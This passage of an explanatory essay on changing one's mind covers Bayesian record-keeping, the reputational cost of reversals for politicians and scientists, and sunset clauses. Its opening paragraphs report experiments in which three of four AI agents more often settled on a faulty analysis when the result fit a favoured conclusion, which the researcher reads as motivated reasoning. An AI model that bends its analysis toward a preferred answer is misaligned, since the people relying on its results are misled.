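An agent might have had a medical reason to treat the two exposures differently, so Yang made a second dataset in which the exposure was harmless and the same mistake made it look harmful. Three of the four agents were now more likely to finish on the faulty analysis when the exposure was alcohol. Yang considers this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning rather than the ordinary influence of prior beliefs. The fourth agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, was much more consistent, usually applying the same rule whatever the result, so the problem does not seem inevitable.

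Clearer instructions helped. GLM-5.2 found harm in 28% of vaccination runs when Yang specified which effect to estimate, and in 46% when he also pointed out that the visits and medication came after the exposure, still far below the 100% for alcohol.

The adviser might reduce these problems by borrowing from blind analysis. She can call the two kinds of delivery "A" and "B", say that a colleague wrote the draft, and ask for the best case against each conclusion in separate conversations, without revealing her own view. Nobody has tested these steps together. Neutral labels would not guarantee a correct analysis, since in Yang's experiments they generally produced answers between the two extremes.

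An AI assistant may be more useful for organising a disagreement than for judging it. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used language models in a dispute about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The models sorted the two camps' claims, picked out the main disagreements and drafted experiments, which the researchers then refined. After two preregistered experiments, the camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged. The study did not compare this with a collaboration without AI, so the experiments might have brought the two sides just as close without the models' help.

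### A half-page record

Suppose that after the first trials, the adviser thinks there is a 30% chance that drones injure more people than the vans they replace. She then receives a new evaluation covering four towns. She would quite like it to show that drones are dangerous, because her signature is still on the letter. She asks a colleague to remove the results, reads the rest and fills in half a page.

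She first writes down her credence and her two reasons for wanting permits, which are injuries and the consent of passers-by. Under method, she notes that the evaluators took injuries from hospital records and compared drones with vans in the same towns, which she thinks is sound. But no drones flew in high winds, which would make them look safer than they are, so she gives less weight to a result in the drones' favour. She then fills in a small table.

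| Possible result | Chance if drones are more dangerous | Chance if they are not | Her credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones injured clearly more people | 50% | 10% | 68% |
| No clear difference | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Drones injured clearly fewer people | 20% | 60% | 13% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. Her starting odds are 3 to 7, and the bottom row has a likelihood ratio of 1/3, which gives odds of 1 to 7, or about 13%. Her figures also imply a 48% chance that the evaluation will favour drones (30% of 20 plus 70% of 60). She writes that if her estimate falls below 20%, she will stop counting injuries as a reason for permits, and that the evaluation could not settle the question of consent.

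The evaluation finds that drones injured clearly fewer people. Her first thought is that hospital records miss minor injuries. The record shows that she read about the hospital records an hour earlier and thought them sound, so she asks whether she would have raised this if drones had done badly. She suspects not, but the objection has some merit because drones might cause more small cuts than vans do. She therefore changes the likelihood ratio from 1/3 to 1/2, which would put her at about 18%. She writes that figure beside the 13% and marks it as a change made after seeing the result.

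Both figures are below 20%, so she stops counting injuries as a reason for permits. She still objects to flights over people who have not agreed to them, and because she wrote that objection down beforehand, she can be fairly sure it isn't a new excuse. If her credence had fallen to 13% using her original figures and risen to 25% after the late objection, the decision would have depended on a judgement she made after she knew which answer she disliked. She would have had good reason to show the page to the colleague who signed the rival letter.

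## Changing a public position without losing credibility

The adviser no longer counts injuries as a reason for drone permits, but she has written this only in a private half-page record. Her name is still on the open letter. Before she says anything in public, she will want to know how much it is likely to damage her credibility. Most of the research on this concerns politicians and scientists, and her job has something in common with both.

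### What a change of position costs a politician

Doherty, Dowling and Miller (2016), in *When is Changing Policy Positions Costly for Politicians?*, gave Americans a short biography of an invented politician called Mark Jones. In one experiment, some people read that he had changed his position on abortion the year before, others read that he had changed it 20 years before, and the rest read nothing about a change. In a second experiment, the change was always recent and concerned abortion, the retirement age, sending troops to fight Islamic State or permits for nuclear power plants. A recent change hurt Jones more than an old one, and the harm varied by issue. Fritz (2023), in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, adds that people were harsher when they felt able to judge an issue for themselves, as most did with abortion. Changing position on a technical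 question such as drone permits may therefore hurt a politician less.

Voters who disliked Jones's old position sometimes welcomed the new one. On abortion and Islamic State, they clearly preferred a Jones who had moved to their side to one who still disagreed with them, but on nuclear plants this preference was borderline. People with no view on the issue have no reason to reward him for changing, and Doherty and colleagues estimate that a politician who changes position usually loses more support than he gains unless a large majority favours the new position.

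A good explanation can prevent much of the damage from changing position. *The Role of Elite Accounts in Mitigating the Negative Effects of Repositioning* (Robison, 2016) reports two experiments with 2,628 American adults in total. In the second, people read about a member of Congress and a bill on patents. An unexplained switch lowered the politician's ratings by 0.40 standard deviations, compared with ratings from people who read nothing about the politician's past positions. When the politician said that new information had prompted the switch, ratings fell by only 0.04, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Explanations helped less in the first experiment, on immigration, where an appeal to fairness halved the drop but weighing up the bill's good and bad effects barely reduced it.

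The new-information explanation worked even though people still thought political motives, such as winning re-election, mattered more to the switch than the politician's own policy views. Keeping quiet is also risky, because people gave lower ratings to a politician accused of switching even when they read that a fact-checker had found the accusation false.

Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) found that new information also helps presidents who go back on their word about military force. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) tested this again with 2,226 people in *Backing Out or Backing In?*. In their scenario, one country invades another, and the president either threatens to send troops or, in the case they added, promises to stay out. The president then keeps to that statement or reverses it. The table shows how many people approved of the president's handling of the crisis.

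| | Kept to the first statement | Reversed it | Reversed it, citing new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| President did not send troops | 51% | 29% | 65% |
| President sent troops | 53% | 41% | 51% |

A president who dropped a threat because of new information did better than one who had never made it. In the 2012 experiment the equivalent figures were 39% and 33%, but that difference could be due to chance. The explanation in these experiments was also unusually strong. People read that going to war was against American interests and that military experts agreed, so they may have been approving of a good decision more than forgiving a change of mind. People who read about a consistent president were not given similar evidence that he was right. An adviser seldom has evidence that settles a question so clearly. *Is There a Trump Effect?* found that a justification also reduced the penalty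 for backing down for two real presidents, Donald Trump and Barack Obama.

Leaders who first defended their position on moral grounds seem to have a harder time changing it credibly. In 2017, Kreps, Laurin and Merritt published fifteen studies with nearly 6,000 participants. *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance* (Fradera, 2018) describes one in which people read that a member of Congress had taken a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage for either a moral or a practical reason. They then read that the politician had switched sides, and why. Politicians who had started with a moral reason seemed more hypocritical than those who had started with a practical one, even to people who agreed with the new position. Leaders who said that an experience, such as spending time with a prisoner on death row, had prompted the change seemed braver but still hypocritical.

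According to Fritz, leaders who had first taken a moral stand seemed clearly more hypocritical in 11 of the 15 studies, but clearly less effective in only five. The average effect was modest. All the leaders in these comparisons had changed their minds, so the results show the added harm to their reputations from having first taken a moral stand, not the total harm from changing position.

Fritz doubts that the public would judge real leaders so harshly. Participants read a few lines from a stranger, without seeing the leader speak or knowing what he stood to gain. The objection is fair, but context can also make people judge a leader more harshly, because a real politician's rivals will attribute the change to an unflattering motive. In Robison's experiments, people heard only the politician's own explanation.

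Robison notes that politicians change position fairly often, which would be strange if it regularly ended their careers. Fritz cites a study of 23 democracies over forty years in which the political scientist Margit Tavits found that voters tolerated shifts on practical questions, such as the economy, but punished shifts on questions of principle. Drone permits involve both kinds of question, since the number of injuries is a practical matter and the consent of passers-by is one of principle.

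### What scientists fear about admitting a mistake

In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another laboratory had twice failed to reproduce a finding. About half imagined the finding was their own, and the rest imagined it was someone else's. In the scenario, the original scientist then wrote online either that "it looks like I was wrong about the effect" or that the effect still seemed real. Participants rated the damage to that scientist's reputation from 1 to 5, with higher numbers meaning more damage.

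| | Admitted the mistake | Did not admit it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants imagining themselves | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| Participants judging someone else | 2.09 | 2.38 |

People expected their own reputations to suffer more than they said a colleague's would in their eyes. They also expected an admission to make almost no difference, although it improved their own judgements of others. On one of the four measures, suspicion of the scientist's other work, they expected an admission to do slight harm.

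This comparison may make scientists seem more forgiving than they are. People who imagined their own failure said what other scientists would think, while the rest said what they themselves would think, and people may believe they are kinder than their colleagues. The participants had also volunteered for a survey about replication, and only 1% called replications unimportant. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* cites research with the American public suggesting that scientists may be right to worry about failed replications. But that research concerns the failure itself, and a scientist whose finding has already failed to replicate can only choose how to respond.

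Reactions to a change of position also depend on who is judging it. Fetterman and Sassenberg describe experiments from the 1970s in which onlookers thought less of people who admitted, after a brief argument, that they had been wrong, while the person who had persuaded them thought more of them. If the adviser changes her mind, the colleague who signed the rival letter may admire her for it, while a journalist who has followed the dispute may not.

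In the scientists' scenario, everybody already knew that the finding had failed. Someone who has privately found her own mistake can also say nothing and hope that nobody notices. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) reports on the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which looked for people in that position by inviting psychologists to describe a published finding of their own that they no longer trusted. The project accepted a case only if the psychologist's own errors had undermined the main result. It excluded cases where the only reason for doubt was that others could not repeat the work.

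The public response was overwhelmingly positive, and the project's website had about 4,700 views. But the first call, which closed in July 2018, produced statements about only six studies. Seven more came in after a draft of the article appeared online. The team also ran an anonymous survey of scientists in several fields, which suggested that losing confidence in one's own findings is common and that scientists rarely say so in public.

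In one statement, Christopher Chabris withdrew his confidence in a 1992 experiment on how 16 chess masters recognise patterns. He and his co-author had tried several rules for discarding odd results and kept one that suited their hypothesis. He separated their claims from the evidence, saying the claims "may be true, but not because of our experiment". In another statement, Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine explained that a colleague had questioned their analysis of hormones and make-up. They checked it over a couple of days, agreed, and asked the journal to retract the article.

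These authors could report details an outsider would have struggled to discover, such as a test they had run and never mentioned. Rohrer and colleagues argue that such admissions save other researchers the expense of repeating doubtful work. But the project did not measure what happened to the authors' reputations, and the people who came forward, who also gained a publication, may have been those with the least to lose.

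The adviser is likely to lose credibility if she switches suddenly, gives no reason, or abandons something she had called a matter of principle. She will probably lose less than she fears if she can point to evidence against her old view that is already public. The hardest case is a mistake that only she knows about, because the research offers little guidance on whether admitting it would help or hurt her credibility. She may still have a duty to tell the minister the truth, because he is making decisions on her advice.

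### Taking a position that can change later

The easiest time to prepare for a change of mind is before taking the position. A letter with two hundred signatories can't state each person's view, so the adviser could have published a short note alongside it. In the note, she could have put the chance that drones would injure more people than vans at 70%, explained that she would want permits either way for the sake of consent, and promised to review her position after two years of trials. When the trials went well, she could have reported the result in the review she had promised.

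Some indirect evidence suggests this would help. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, breaking a promise to stay out of a war hurt the president's standing less than dropping a threat. They suggest that people may have heard the promise as applying only "at this time", so joining the war later did not seem to contradict it. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, audiences forgive a change more easily when the original statement left room for one. The Asilomar organisers left room for change by calling their safety rules a first assessment.

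It should also help if the adviser says which of her two reasons depends on the injury figures. If she had written only that unlicensed drones were an outrage, a later change based on those figures would look like the moral retreat that people in the 2017 studies found hypocritical. But she shouldn't disguise a moral objection as a practical one to make it easier to drop.

Someone who sets a condition for review promises to reconsider her position, but not to reach a particular conclusion. That promise is easier to keep than one to switch sides if, for example, injuries fall below a certain number, but it is also easier to satisfy with a token review. She can make it harder to evade by naming the evidence she will read and the month in which she will publish her conclusion.

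### Announcing the change

When she announces the change, she should quote her old position in its original words, because if she softens it, someone may find the letter and read it out. Robison's results suggest that audiences readily accept new information as a reason for changing position, so people who changed for other reasons may be tempted to use it as an excuse. She should therefore name the new evidence and say when it appeared, so that readers can check. If she changed her mind by thinking harder about old evidence, she should say that instead.

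She should then say what has not changed, so that people don't assume she has switched sides completely. Finally, she should correct the briefings and web pages that still carry her old estimate, because people who find only an old briefing will not know that she has revised the estimate.

Fritz advises leaders to explain a change in person and in detail, and to build a relationship with the public over time, because people look for signs of sincerity. He concedes that they are poor at reading those signs, since studies put their accuracy at detecting lies at about 54%, when guessing would give 50%. The adviser would do better to rely on details that people can check. A statement from her might read:

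> In my open letter on delivery drones, I called for a law requiring companies to have a permit to fly over towns. I thought there was a 70% chance that drones would injure more people than the vans they replace. I now think the chance is about 18%, because of two years of trials and a new evaluation in four towns, where drones injured clearly fewer people than vans did. I could still be wrong, because the evaluators used hospital records, which miss minor injuries, and no drones flew in high winds. I no longer support permits on safety grounds, but I still think companies should not fly over people who have had no say in the matter. I would now replace the national permit with a rule that each town must agree to the flights. The present permits should stay until Parliament reviews the law next spring, because residents and companies have made plans around them. I have corrected my briefing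 on the ministry's website, and I will look at this again when we have figures for flights in high winds.

Nobody has tested this wording, and some opponents will quote its two numbers against each other. It also leaves out any claim that she was right to sign the letter given what she knew at the time. She may well have been, but defending the old position in the same few paragraphs would probably sound like an excuse.

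She should tell her fellow signatories before she tells the press. Some will have relied on her name when they decided to sign, and they may want to check the evaluation themselves or prepare a reply.

### Rules that make it easier for organisations to change

An organisation can rely less on people's willingness to admit mistakes. The simplest way is to set a review date, on which somebody has to examine a policy and report. If nobody acts on the report, the policy stays in force. A sunset clause instead ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. If the drone law had a five-year sunset clause, members of Parliament who had voted for it could let it lapse without voting to repeal it. Those who wanted to keep it would have to argue for it again.

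Sunset clauses do not guarantee that anyone looks at the evidence. When the US Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set sixteen surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It extended them briefly, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. A useful law can also lapse because the legislature is busy or because opponents only have to delay a vote. Before the expiry date, companies may put off buying equipment that they would need only if the law is renewed. A review date is probably the better choice where people need a stable rule, and a sunset clause where the main danger is that a hasty rule will stay in force after the reasons for it are gone.

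An organisation can also tie a commitment to stated conditions, for example by promising to stop requiring permits if injuries stay below a certain level. The condition should be unlikely to be met by chance. Suppose drones injure one person in every 50,000 flights on average, and the ministry promises to drop the permit requirement after a year without injuries. If companies make 50,000 flights a year, the chance of a year without injuries is about 37% even if drones have become no safer. With 250,000 flights, it is below 1%. The ministry should therefore specify a minimum number of flights as well as a number of injuries. It should also name someone outside the licensing office to decide whether the condition has been met. This can be hard to judge, as Anthropic found with its thresholds for pausing.

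People also find it easier to report failure if their superiors judge how they made a decision and not only how it turned out. Researchers call this process accountability, as opposed to outcome accountability. Suppose careful officials choose schemes that succeed 70% of the time, and careless ones choose schemes that succeed 50% of the time. If a minister thinks an official is equally likely to be careful or careless, one failed scheme should lower his confidence that she is careful only from 50% to about 38%. He would learn much more from reading what she wrote when she chose the scheme. If he punishes every failure, he gives careful officials a reason to keep bad schemes running.

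In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw tested several remedies for escalation of commitment, using a business exercise in which people decided whether to put more money into a choice that had gone badly. Three remedies reduced the amount they put in: making a bad result less threatening to the person who had made the choice, setting minimum targets in advance and changing policy if the choice missed them, and telling people that others would judge how they decided rather than the result.

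The study was a laboratory exercise, so it can't show how the remedies would work on a minister who has defended a scheme for years. But two of them are easy to try. Before the drone scheme starts, the ministry could write down the lowest performance it would accept and tell officials that reviewers will read their reasoning.

Process accountability can fail as well. Officials may learn to produce tidy files for decisions already made, and a careful process that keeps giving bad results is probably flawed. Merely asking people to justify themselves isn't enough, since that made experienced Danish councillors more biased. Experiments on accountability suggest that it works better when officials know about the review before they choose a side and don't know the reviewers' preferences.

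### When it is right to stay firm

Some reversals should carry a penalty, because the prospect of one can make leaders think before they commit themselves. *Accountability of Politicians in International Crises and the Nature of Audience Cost* models a leader who may be tempted to start a crisis that her private information does not justify. In the model, citizens do best if a leader who starts a crisis and backs down is always less likely to keep her job than one who leaves things as they are. The same reasoning applies to open letters. If signatories faced no penalty for withdrawing, more people would sign without reading the evidence, and a minister would learn less from their names.

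This argument supports some penalty for careless commitments, but not for every correction. Penalizing an adviser who reports new evidence as much as one who never looked at any would teach both to keep quiet. The minister can tell them apart by asking what each knew at the time of signing.

Other people also make plans around commitments. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, people who disapproved of a president's reversal often worried about whether other countries would believe American promises. This was true whether he had dropped a threat or broken a promise to stay out of a conflict. An ally who has sent its own troops because of a promise loses more from a reversal than someone who has only heard an opinion.

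Revising a promise needs more justification than revising a belief. An adviser who believes drones are dangerous should revise that belief as soon as she has good evidence against it, because she doesn't owe it to anyone to keep believing it. Suppose a minister has promised the residents of a town that no drones will fly there at night for three years, and some families have bought houses under the route because of it. After a year, new evidence shows that night flights are quieter and safer than he thought. He should say so, but he still has a good reason to keep the promise for the remaining two years, unless the residents release him from it or waiting would cause serious harm, as it might if patients were going without urgent medicines. If he does break the promise, he owes the residents notice, perhaps compensation, and a fuller explanation than that the evidence has changed.

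The value of a commitment between rivals can depend on their keeping it even when they would rather break it. If two companies agree to delay a risky product, but one adds that it will wait only as long as waiting seems sensible, the other has little reason to hold back.

People can also call their stubbornness firmness to make it sound respectable. An adviser who says she must stand by a commitment should be able to name the people who rely on it and say what they would lose if she abandoned it. If she can't name anyone who would be worse off, she is probably protecting herself. She can also ask the people who rely on her, since they may have read the same evaluation and be waiting for someone else to speak first.

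Conditions that make a promise easier to revise also make it less useful to the people who rely on it. A ministry that promises no night flights "unless circumstances change" has told families almost nothing. If it instead promises none for three years, except for emergency deliveries requested by a hospital, it keeps some freedom to change course and families can still plan around the promise.
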